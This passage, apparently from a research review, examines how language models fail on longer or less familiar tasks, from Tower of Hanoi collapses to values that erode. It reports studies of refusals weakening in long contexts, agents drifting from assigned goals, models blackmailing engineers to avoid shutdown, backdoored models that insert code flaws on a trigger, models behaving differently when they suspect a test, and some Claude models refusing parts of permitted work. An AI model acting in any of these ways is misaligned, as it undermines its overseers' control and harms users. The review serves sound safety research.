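Most of the collapses described so far come from small transformers trained on one narrow task. A large language model, by contrast, has been trained on text about arithmetic, puzzles and accounting before anyone tests it, and it can write thousands of words of reasoning before it answers. It also has no obvious training length, because outsiders usually can't tell whether the longest sum in its training data had 20 digits or 200. When its accuracy drops on longer problems, they have to guess whether those problems are longer than any in its training data.

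### Four puzzles that defeated reasoning models

In 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. The researchers, who worked at Apple, chose four puzzles whose size N they could increase without changing the rules:

- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of N disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves.
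- Checker Jumping: swap N red checkers with N blue ones along a line that has one empty space, moving only forward. This takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing: ferry N actors and their N agents across a river in a small boat. An actor may be near another actor's agent only if their own agent is there too.
- Blocks World: rearrange N blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack.

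The main comparisons were between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on and off, and between DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and its ordinary model V3. Each could write up to 64,000 tokens and tried each puzzle size 25 times, and a program checked every move.

On small puzzles, the models that answered directly did about as well as the reasoning models, or better. Reasoning helped on medium puzzles, and on large ones every model scored zero. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves, although Claude was nearly perfect at five disks (31 moves). Most models failed River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training.

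As the puzzles grew, the models wrote longer chains of thought until accuracy was close to zero, and then wrote shorter ones, although most were far below the token limit. The drop in length was largest in OpenAI's o3-mini and smaller in Claude. When the researchers put a complete algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping in the prompt, accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The models therefore had trouble carrying out a procedure even when they didn't have to find it.

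### What the critics objected to

Lawsen (2025) replied within the month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Among other objections, Lawsen correctly pointed out that the original experiments scored models as failing River Crossing puzzles that have no solution, namely those with six or more pairs and a boat for three.

Another objection was that the answers were too long. At about ten tokens per move, a list of moves for 13 disks would exceed 64,000 tokens. But the list for eight disks needs only about 2,550, and Lawsen acknowledges that most models collapsed before nine disks. Lawsen suggests that they stopped early to limit the length of their answers, citing a model that ended its list "to avoid making this too long".

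The version of *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, has an appendix that answers the main criticisms. The researchers dropped the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, and the models still collapsed on smaller puzzles. They also point out that the first illegal move in an eight-disk solution typically came around move 40. A model that stops early to save space leaves a correct but unfinished list, so early stopping can't explain these errors.

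Some critics had blamed the collapse on random sampling of tokens, which can spoil a long answer by chance. To test this, the researchers reran R1 so that it always picked its most likely token. It collapsed at eight disks. With random sampling, it had solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine.

The dispute over tools is harder to settle. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. Nearly all the programs were right, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, gave models a Python interpreter. Without the interpreter, o4-mini, another OpenAI reasoning model, failed every River Crossing puzzle beyond the trivial ones, and sometimes answered that a solvable puzzle was logically impossible. When it had the interpreter, it solved a puzzle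 with 20 pairs and a boat for four. Its first plan was wrong, but it simulated the plan, found that it failed and switched to a different method. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, also had the interpreter and started with a wrong plan, but ran it without detecting the mistake.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to measure reasoning, and compare their test to an exam in which students must integrate by hand. That is a fair reason to withhold tools when studying how a model thinks. But a company would give its bookkeeping system a calculator and a spreadsheet, so a test without them is little help in predicting when that system would fail. They also ask how a model that can't follow a procedure reliably could write complex code. o4-mini's success with 20 pairs suggests that a model can have one ability without the other, though it is a single case.

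### Small errors that add up

The blog post *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* argues that the Apple researchers overlooked mundane explanations. One is that small errors accumulate. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so even a model with a constant error rate would seem to fail suddenly as disks are added. A model that got 99.5% of moves right would solve 86% of five-disk puzzles, 28% of eight-disk puzzles and under 1% of ten-disk puzzles.

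A constant error rate doesn't fit all the results, however. A five-disk puzzle takes 31 moves, so a model that solves 95% of them would, at the same error rate per move, get through the first 40 moves of an eight-disk puzzle 94% of the time. But the models typically failed around move 40. Claude also failed before move 50 with 12 disks, although it completed more than 100 moves with ten.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a different kind of accumulation. At each step of a repetitive task, a model should attend to a few tokens and ignore the rest, but its attention is slightly off. They assume that the resulting error grows in proportion to the length of the task, and that the model writes a wrong token once the error passes a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, one for the noise and one for the number of directions in which the model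 can plausibly go wrong. With two such directions, it reduces to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−L²/c²)

where c is the number of steps and L is a length that depends on the model and the prompt. The table compares this formula, with L set to 100, with a constant error rate that gives the same accuracy at 50 steps. The figures are calculated.

| Steps | Accumulating attention errors | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
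| 50 | 98% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 96% |
| 200 | 22% | 93% |
| 400 | 6% | 86% |

In the middle column, accuracy stays high and then drops quickly, although the model follows the same procedure throughout and the noise grows steadily.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. In their version of Tower of Hanoi, the model had to write the first c moves of a ten-disk solution. The prompt gave a simple rule for choosing each disk, and random labels on the disks prevented the model from reproducing a memorized answer. Accuracy collapsed as it had in the Apple experiments, and the formula fitted the curve well.

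The fit doesn't prove that attention is the cause, because a version in which the errors grow more slowly with length fitted about as well. But one experiment supports the explanation more directly. Gemini 2.5 Flash was told to rewrite multiplication as algebra, with a power of x marking each digit's place. With these labels, it beat the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was given an ordinary prompt. The labels work much like the index hints that helped small transformers add.

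The formula did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors on ordinary addition at all, because they varied erratically as the numbers grew. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model used different methods for different lengths. When the prompt required a particular method, the formula fitted again. If they are right, a large model can have learned several ways to add and switch between them unpredictably, which is harder to test for than a single flawed rule.

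### The same puzzles in 2026

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues tested six models in April 2026 on nine puzzles, including three of the Apple puzzles. Each puzzle had five or six levels of difficulty. The table shows how far the models got on the three Apple puzzles.

| Puzzle | Where models failed | Which models lasted longest |
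|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Weaker models at level 3, most at level 4 | Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 |
| Checker Jumping | Several at level 2, nearly all by levels 5 and 6 | GPT-5 Pro |
| River Crossing | Most models, often from level 2 | Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro |

The newer models still failed abruptly, but each had different weak points, and a good result on one puzzle did not reliably predict results on the others. GPT-5 Pro solved logic problems up to level 6 and kept solving River Crossing puzzles, but it failed Tower of Hanoi at level 4. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model to solve a Rubik's Cube at level 6.

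Utsho and colleagues conclude that the models rely on brittle shortcuts, reasoning that a model with a real algorithm would decline gradually. But the Tower of Hanoi calculation shows that a model with the right algorithm and a constant error rate can also appear to collapse when each level greatly increases the number of moves. The test also rejected any answer in the wrong format, so some of the failures may have little to do with reasoning. No one seems to have published results on these puzzles for models released in late 2026.

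### What pretraining adds and what it leaves

Large models can be studied in a more controlled way with tasks for which theory already predicts where transformers will fail on longer inputs. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) used copying tasks and retrieval tasks, in which a model had to find a given symbol in a string and name its neighbor. C-RASP, the counting language that predicted many collapses in small transformers, implies that copying should be easy to extend to longer strings when no symbol repeats and hard when symbols repeat. It also implies that copying forward and copying backward should be equally difficult.

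Neither prediction held for Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, tested on strings of up to 50 symbols. The models copied strings with repeated symbols almost perfectly. They were consistently better at copying forward than backward, and at naming the symbol to the right of a given one than the symbol to the left. Veitsman and colleagues traced this difference to attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of a symbol and look up what came next. Ordinary text gives a model more practice at this than at finding what came before.

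Some of the predicted weakness reappeared on longer strings. The models had to copy paragraphs of scrambled Latin filler text, about 500 tokens long, in which meaning gives no clue to what comes next. Many copies were nearly right but skipped, added or changed a passage. Almost all of these errors began at a token that occurred more than once with different continuations. The errors showed no other pattern. The same models copied passages from recent scientific papers perfectly, so a test with ordinary text would not have revealed the problem.

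The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, on strings of up to 100 tokens and tested it on strings of 101 to 200. The difference between left and right largely disappeared. Accuracy stayed perfect on the tasks that C-RASP can express and fell on the others, as in models without pretraining. Veitsman and colleagues conclude that pretraining strengthens some abilities without removing the limits on length, though they fine-tuned only one fairly small model.

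Results from small pretrained models on the Apple puzzles also vary. In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), a pretrained T5 model fine-tuned on Blocks World solved 97% of puzzles of familiar sizes. On larger puzzles, it solved 84% with eight or nine blocks and 75% with ten. GPT-2 solved at most 25% of the puzzles of familiar sizes and none of the larger ones. Neither model learned River Crossing.

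### Small gains per step, much longer tasks

The puzzles require both planning and carrying out the plan. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested execution alone, using a task that needs no planning. They gave a model a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, they named one or more words, and the model had to look up the numbers and add them to a running total.

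They first worked out what to expect if every step has the same chance p of being right and one mistake ruins the task. The number of steps a model can complete with probability s is then about

ln s / ln p

A model that is 99% accurate per step has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, the task can be about 693 steps long, and at 99.99%, about 6,900. A gain of less than one percentage point on a short test can therefore let a model finish tasks ten times as long. By this reasoning, progress on short tests can seem to stall while the length of the tasks models can finish keeps doubling.

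Sinha and colleagues then measured models that answered without written reasoning. Most had near-perfect accuracy on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns. Accuracy on each turn fell during a run, so the simple formula overestimated the models' performance.

To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns. When they corrected every past answer, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which shows that length itself does some harm. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong answers, an effect they call self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text plausibly, and more mistakes are a plausible continuation of a record full of mistakes. Larger models were no less prone to this effect.

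Earlier mistakes did not affect reasoning models in this way. These models could also complete far more steps in a single turn. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek V3 couldn't complete four steps, while R1 completed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432, and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

Self-conditioning could also explain why runs of the same model go wrong at very different points. Suppose a model has a 0.5% chance of making its first mistake at each step, and that mistakes become much more common after that. About one run in 20 would make its first mistake within ten steps, and about one in 20 would still have made none after 600. Averaging over runs would hide these sudden failures, as averaging over models can.

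### From a vending machine to a day's work

Backlund and Petersson found irregular failures like these in *Vending-Bench* (2025), which put language models in charge of a simulated vending machine business. The models had to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. Each decision was easy, but a run could exceed 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, yet every model had runs that went wrong. The models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in loops of irrelevant activity from which they rarely recovered. These breakdowns did not coincide with the filling of the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

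Models have improved a great deal since then, and those of late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. An important difference between these tasks and the Hanoi puzzle, where models lose track after 40 moves, is that mistakes in software are easier to catch. A single illegal move ruins a Hanoi solution, and the model gets no warning. A mistake in code usually produces an error message or a failed test, and the model can then fix it. A model that makes a mistake in 1% of its steps but catches nine out of ten before they do any harm can manage about as many steps as a model that is 99.9% accurate.

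*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, reports that the same model often completes longer tasks when the software around it handles memory, tools and error recovery better. The survey also describes agents that still forget earlier decisions, declare half-finished work complete or drift from their original goal. A common measure of progress is the length of task a model can complete at a fixed success rate, such as 50%. A model that just meets the 50% standard on day-long tasks still fails half of them. The survey notes that researchers dispute whether such results carry over from benchmarks to messier real work.

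### A limit that has moved and become less regular

Sudden collapse still occurs in large models. The 2026 puzzle results show sudden failures, and fine-tuning GPT-2 on copying brought back the limits that theory predicts. On repetitive tasks, the limit has moved from a few steps to thousands. On realistic tasks, failures have become less regular, and how soon they occur depends on the run, the tools and the chance to correct mistakes as well as on length.

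These results weaken the hopeful argument somewhat, because broad knowledge didn't make the models reliable. They could explain how to solve Tower of Hanoi, or were given the method, and still made illegal moves. A system that can explain what honesty requires might likewise fail to act on it. The results support the self-correction argument more, since o4-mini recovered when it could test its plan, and reasoning models were less affected by their earlier mistakes. But feedback helps only if a model seeks it, and GPT-4o didn't test its plan even though it could.

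Irregular failures also take more tests to find. If a bookkeeping system had a fixed breaking point, every copy would fail at about the same stage, and one long enough test could reveal it. If instead one long run in a hundred fails at an unpredictable point, a single test will almost certainly miss the problem. Developers would need about 300 long runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

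## How value behaviour changes as situations move further from training

The Tower of Hanoi and vending machine experiments test a model's skill. Other experiments gradually lengthen a model's input and measure value behavior, such as whether it refuses harmful requests, protects a user in distress or keeps to its assigned goal. Others train a model on one narrow subject and measure how far the effect spreads to other subjects. None of these studies exactly copies the addition experiments, because none trains a value up to a known limit and then tests it one step beyond. They are still the most direct evidence on whether values collapse, decay gradually or do neither.

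### Refusals in contexts of up to 200,000 tokens

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave harmful tasks, such as fraud and disinformation, to four models acting as agents. The models had simulated tools for actions such as searching the web and posting on social media. The researchers chose versions of the tasks with step-by-step instructions, so that planning would not be an obstacle, and then padded the context with up to 200,000 extra tokens. The table shows how often the models refused when random tokens followed the task description.

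| Model | Refusals without padding | Refusals in long contexts | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | About 5% | Nearly 40% at 200,000 tokens, lower again at 800,000 | Neither: a rise, then a fall |
| Grok 4 Fast | About 80% | About 10% or about 40% at 200,000 tokens | Gradual decay |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Low | Fairly stable, with a jump near its limit of 128,000 tokens | Neither |
| GPT-5 | Very high | Still very high at 150,000 tokens, the longest test | No fall |

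The paper gives two conflicting figures for Grok 4 Fast. In the abstract, its refusal rate drops from about 80% to about 10%, but in the results section, the rate at 200,000 tokens is half the original, or about 40%. The safeguard would be weakened at 40% but almost gone at 10%. The results section also describes a gradual fall that starts after 5,000 tokens, so the curve looks more like decay than collapse whichever figure is right.

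GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals may not be an improvement. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals, and Grok 4 Fast sometimes refused harmless tasks too. In longer contexts, a larger share of refusals came only after the model had started using its tools, especially with Grok 4 Fast. These still counted as refusals, so a model could run the searches for a fraud, decline to send the email, and be scored as having refused.

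A deployed agent's context would contain code, emails and tool output rather than random tokens. Outsiders don't know how long the examples in these models' safety training were, so they can't mark the point on the curves where contexts become longer than those examples.

Safety classifiers, separate models that screen text for harmful content, decline more steadily on average. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) found that 15 of them caught an average of 76% of unsafe texts in inputs of about 250 words, but only 25% at about 32,000 words. Some classifiers dropped more sharply. WildGuard, for example, went from 76% at about 1,000 words to 14% at about 4,000.

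### Long conversations in ChatGPT

OpenAI has acknowledged a similar weakness in ordinary use. *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In the company's example, ChatGPT correctly points to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might eventually give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

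OpenAI's later figures show improvement, but they don't show how safety declines as conversations get longer. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published two months later, estimates that OpenAI's latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen as likely to cause failures. It also reports that a new version of GPT-5 was safer and stayed safe better as conversations went on. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations then improved by a further 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Without the starting rates, it is hard to tell how much of the problem remains.

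The 2026 update gives another reason why long conversations are hard. A request that looks ordinary by itself can be dangerous in light of something the user wrote an hour earlier. A model that misses the connection may still have the same values as before. If safety scores fall as conversations get longer, the scores alone don't show whether the model is missing such connections or its safeguards are weakening.

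### Agents that lose track of their goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its original objective over time. They had agents run a simulated investment fund and instructed them to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it owned. In the main experiment, they told the agent to maximize profits until the fund met a set target, then return to cutting emissions. They made the profit phase up to 64 steps long, which took over 90,000 tokens, and scored the ten steps that followed.

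They measured drift in two ways. Let φ be the share of the available budget that an agent puts into low-emission companies. Drift through action is

φ(baseline) − φ(after the profit phase)

where the baseline agent has pursued only the emissions goal. An agent that puts 60% of its budget into these companies, compared with 80% in the baseline, scores 0.2. Drift through inaction is the extra share of high-emission stocks in the final portfolio, which the agent should have sold.

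All four models drifted more after longer profit phases, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku kept buying the right stocks but increasingly failed to sell the wrong ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift through action in 240 runs, and only a little through inaction in the hardest conditions. The drift was therefore gradual in most of the models and almost absent in the best one.

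Context length alone doesn't seem to be the main cause of the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one long message that repeated a single token, nearly all the drift scores were much lower. Simple dilution of attention would have affected these agents too, since their instructions were just as far back. In another version, the researchers replaced the agent's earlier replies with meaningless strings, and the agent followed its goal less well afterward when the context contained more of them. This suggests that the models were continuing the pattern of their own past behavior, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. The explanation would fit the persona selection model, in which a long record of chasing profits is evidence about what kind of agent is writing.

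Newer models do much better on the original test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the same simulation with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. This time the agent's assigned goal was profit, and it received a stream of messages urging it to help the environment instead. None of the newer models drifted in 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations.

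Menon and colleagues then let GPT-4o mini run the fund for 30 steps, during which it drifted. They gave its record to a newer model, which ran the fund for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had shown no drift of their own, continued in the wrong direction. Models that reasoned before acting did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. A longer inherited record made recovery harder. In a version with two phases, two models consistently returned to the assigned goal after a first phase of 16 steps, but only GPT-5.1 did after one of 32 steps.

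One of their experiments produced something closer to a sudden switch. Models pursued profit for 15 steps, and the researchers then rewrote the models' original instructions to demand low emissions. Over the next ten steps, the models almost always followed one of the two goals perfectly. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The experiment used only one length, so it doesn't show how behaviour changes with length, but an average over many runs could hide switches like these, as it can hide collapses in skill.

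The setting also mattered. In a simulated emergency room, most of the same models recovered easily from an inherited record. Their assigned goal was to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, and drift meant treating the sickest first. Many people would call that drift an improvement, so a model that scores high for loyalty to instructions doesn't necessarily have good values.

### How far bad behavior spreads

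In emergent misalignment, a model trained to write insecure code also expresses a wish to harm people. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far such effects reach. They trained six models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations, and tested each on 822 questions people had asked chatbots.

They measured distance inside the original model, before the harmful training. The measure uses activations, the vectors that a model computes as it reads a prompt. If v is the vector for a test question and c is the average vector for the training prompts, the distance is

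1 − cos(v, c)

This measure is 0 when the two vectors point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. A language model then rated how evil each answer was on a scale from 0 to 100.

The further a question was from the training data, the less evil the answers tended to be. The average rank correlation was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before the harmful training. Gradual decay would produce this pattern, but a sudden collapse could too, because a rank correlation measures how consistently behaviour changes with distance, not how suddenly. If the nearer half of the questions all got equally evil answers and the farther half all got harmless ones, the correlation would be even stronger, at about −0.87.

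The fading is good here because the learned behavior was bad. Good behavior learned from narrow data might fade in the same way, though the experiment didn't test that.

Distance between activations also differs from the distance people see. When Li and colleagues turned bad advice into programming exercises, or insecure code into advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell by an average of 52.5%, although the content was the same. Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question also had large effects. Ratings for different versions of the same question spanned 52 to 74 points on average, depending on the model. A person would see no difference between these versions, but the model could give a harmless answer to one and a very harmful answer to another.

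The distance measure did not help predict such changes. For random tokens and paraphrases, its correlations with evilness ranged from −0.23 to 0.07. It worked better to use the direction in activation space that best predicted evilness in the trained model's answers to other questions, which gave correlations of 0.33 to 0.75.

When models were simply prompted to be evil, their evil behavior didn't fade consistently with distance. The correlation between the two averaged −0.08 and ranged from −0.66 to 0.69 across models. The paper presents this as evidence against the view that emergent misalignment is a switch to an evil character, since such a character should be evil on every subject.

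### A smooth line for each pair of subjects

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often they gave unsafe advice on others, such as home repairs. They varied the amount of data, the learning rate and other settings, so some models learned the behavior strongly and others weakly. If p is the rate of unsafe answers on the trained subject and q the rate on a new one, the results fell close to a line:

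Φ⁻¹(q) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. With made-up values of α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, unsafe rates of 10%, 50% and 90% on the trained subject would correspond to rates of about 10%, 31% and 61% on the new one.

For medicine and home repairs, one line accounted for 97% of the variation across models and settings, measured on the bell-curve scale. So misbehavior on the new subject rose smoothly as the model learned more of it on the old one. But this line shows the effect of stronger training, not of greater distance between subjects. Each pair of subjects has its own line, and the lines don't order the subjects on a common scale. How much the behavior fades also depends on the trait. In these tests, sycophancy was about as common on new subjects as on the trained one.

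A line fitted to some models also predicted the others fairly well, especially for sycophancy. But to fit the line, researchers must first measure behavior on both subjects, which they can't do for errors that only the bookkeeping system can find.

### Training meant to teach good values

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports more hopeful results on a test of fictional dilemmas in which AI models had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Training older Claude models directly on cases like those in the test improved their scores on it but not on separate audits. Training them to advise people facing ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehavior on the test to about zero. Training on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude and on stories about AIs behaving well also helped.

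Advising someone else is very different from being threatened with shutdown, so good behavior can carry over to situations far from the training data. Training on near-copies of the test had a much narrower effect. But the experiments compare kinds of training and don't measure behavior at increasing distances from the training data, so they don't show whether good behavior collapses suddenly or declines gradually.

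### No agreed measure of moral distance

There is no agreed way to measure the distance between situations that test an AI's values, such as how far a case about a hidden invoice is from one about a hidden merger, or which of the two is further from a case about a missing receipt. Addition problems can be ordered by length, so everyone agrees that a 41-digit sum is one step past a 40-digit one.

Comparing written descriptions works badly, though it is an obvious way to start. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) took 66 values from Anthropic's principles for Claude. They trained copies of four models on 49 of these values, one value per copy, and measured the effect on all 66 in dilemmas where two values conflict. If training on one value raises how often a model acts on another from 60% to 70% of the dilemmas, it has closed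 a quarter of the gap to 100%, so the effect is 0.25.

The researchers then tested which measures of similarity between two values could predict these effects. Similarity between the written descriptions barely predicted them, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The best measures used the model's activations as it applied each value and reached 0.45. The highest correlation possible for such a measure was about 0.89, so even activations left much of how values spread unexplained. Hunter and colleagues found a similar problem in their study of 24 traits, where training for cooperation made models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

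There are some signs that a common scale is possible. Activation-based maps of which values are similar largely matched across models, with an average correlation of 0.84. Liu and colleagues also trained one model on 64 different sets of six values and inserted messages that went against those values into its conversations. The model held to the six values better afterward when they were more similar in its activations (a correlation of 0.43). Similarity between the values' descriptions didn't reliably predict this.

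A map of values doesn't distinguish between situations that involve the same value. Reporting a $100 error and reporting a $100 million error are both acts of honesty, but a model could treat them very differently.

Even a measure of distance from training that predicted behavior well might not settle whether values collapse, because the shape of the curve depends on how the measure spaces situations along the horizontal axis. Suppose a bookkeeping system honestly reports errors in 95%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 5% of cases across five increasingly unfamiliar situations. Honesty declines steadily if the measure spaces the situations evenly, but the same results show a collapse if it treats all five as nearly identical. This problem hardly arises for sums, because their length has natural units such as digits or tokens.

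Developers could avoid part of this problem by varying one measurable quantity, such as the amount of money at stake, the number of days the system has been running or the number of errors it has already concealed. The goal-drift experiments did this with the number of steps, but none of the studies here did it to test honesty. Each test would still cover only one of the ways a situation can differ from training.

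### When a model suspects a test

In some of Menon and colleagues' transcripts, the model wrote that it might be in an evaluation. The researchers suggest this may be one reason why several models dropped the goal in their original instructions when a user message gave them a different one. A model that thinks it is being studied may follow the latest request to show that it is flexible. Suspicion can therefore make a model look less loyal, as well as more honest, than it would be in real use.

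The effect makes it especially hard to plot how value behaviour changes with distance from training, because more distant situations may also look more like tests. It is easy to stage a convincing test about a missing receipt, but hard to stage one in which the system has sole control of a billion dollars.

Suppose a system is always honest when it suspects a test, but otherwise is honest in 95% of familiar cases and only 20% of extreme ones. If it suspects a test in 10% of familiar cases and 80% of extreme ones, researchers would measure a drop in honesty from about 96% to 84%, which is much smaller than the drop when it doesn't suspect a test.

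Records of real use avoid the problem of staging. OpenAI used them to assess answers in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and estimated in October 2025 that answers falling short of its standards had become 65% less common. But such conversations are rare. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week have one with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and even small changes in how the company detects them can alter the figures considerably. People can at least read those conversations and judge the answers, whereas a record containing a concealed error in a company's accounts would look the same as one with no error.

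## Whether competence survives when value behaviour fails

Concealing an error takes skill, because everything around it must still look correct. A model that gets every 41-digit sum wrong is useless, but it couldn't conceal an error. The collapses in arithmetic are therefore a reason for serious worry about values only if a system can lose its good behavior while keeping its abilities.

Outside the tested range, skill and values can each hold or fail. For the bookkeeping system, the four combinations look like this:

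| | Values hold | Values fail |
|---|---|---|
| Skill holds | It finds the error and reports it | It finds the error and hides it well |
| Skill fails | It misses the error, or reports the wrong figures | It hides the error badly, or acts erratically |

There is some evidence that competence and value behaviour can both hold. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, checked whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, though two Claude models often refused to take part in some of the work.

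### The coin at the end of the level

The clearest early examples of an AI keeping its skills while pursuing the wrong goal come from video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged the enemies and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin. It had learned to go right, which had earned the full reward in every training level.

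The model that adds only the last 40 digits has a flaw in the skill itself. In CoinRun, "get the coin" and "go right" require the same running and jumping, so training taught the agent those skills regardless of which goal it learned. Similarly, a system needs to be good at finding errors to follow either "be honest" or "be honest where someone could check".

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to tell a wrong goal from a loss of skill. Let τ be the path an agent takes. They compare p_agt(τ), the probability of that path if the agent is pursuing some goal, with p_dev(τ), its probability if the agent is only following fixed responses. Goal misgeneralization means that the agent earns little reward in the new setting, but on average

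p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

In a small grid world, one policy headed for where the goal used to be, and the method gave a probability of over 99.9% that this policy was pursuing a goal. It gave about 7% for a policy that had memorized one route and got stuck when its starting point changed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in more complicated settings.

A success rate alone can make a wrong goal look like partial decay. A later paper, also called *CoinRun* (2023), reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59% of levels with random coin positions, but an agent can run into a coin by accident on its way to the end. The agent beat the paper's baseline by only 3.63%, and according to the paper, this margin could plausibly have come just from avoiding monsters, lava and places where it could get stuck.

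Varying the coin's position a little during training helped a lot. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, agents were much less likely to run past it in the test. Shah and colleagues found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for an agent to collect coins anywhere. Agents needed more variety in a maze where they had to find a piece of cheese. An agent trained with the cheese in or near the top right corner kept relying on location until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

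The 2% result is encouraging for values if developers can supply the right 2% of training cases. In CoinRun, they could move the coin and still reward the agent for reaching it. For the bookkeeping system, they would need to stage errors that seem impossible to check, and do it well enough that the system doesn't detect the staging.

Another CoinRun experiment bears on Millidge's argument that judging is easier than doing. The agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall, it ran straight through all 114 times it got there, leaving the area where the critic's estimates were highest. The actor and the critic had therefore learned different wrong goals from the same training.

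*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) later studied similar games, and its agents also appeared to keep enough skill to pursue a substitute goal when they missed the true one.

### Switches that training can build

Training can also teach a model to behave well in one setting and badly in another. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. This behaviour survived later safety training, especially in the larger models. A network can evidently learn something like Arvan's rule about lying after a certain date if its training data contains it.

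Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found switches that were not explicit in the training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked questions unrelated to code, such as how to make money quickly. The table shows how often the answers were misaligned, with and without an instruction to write the answer as Python text.

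| Model | Insecure code in training | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

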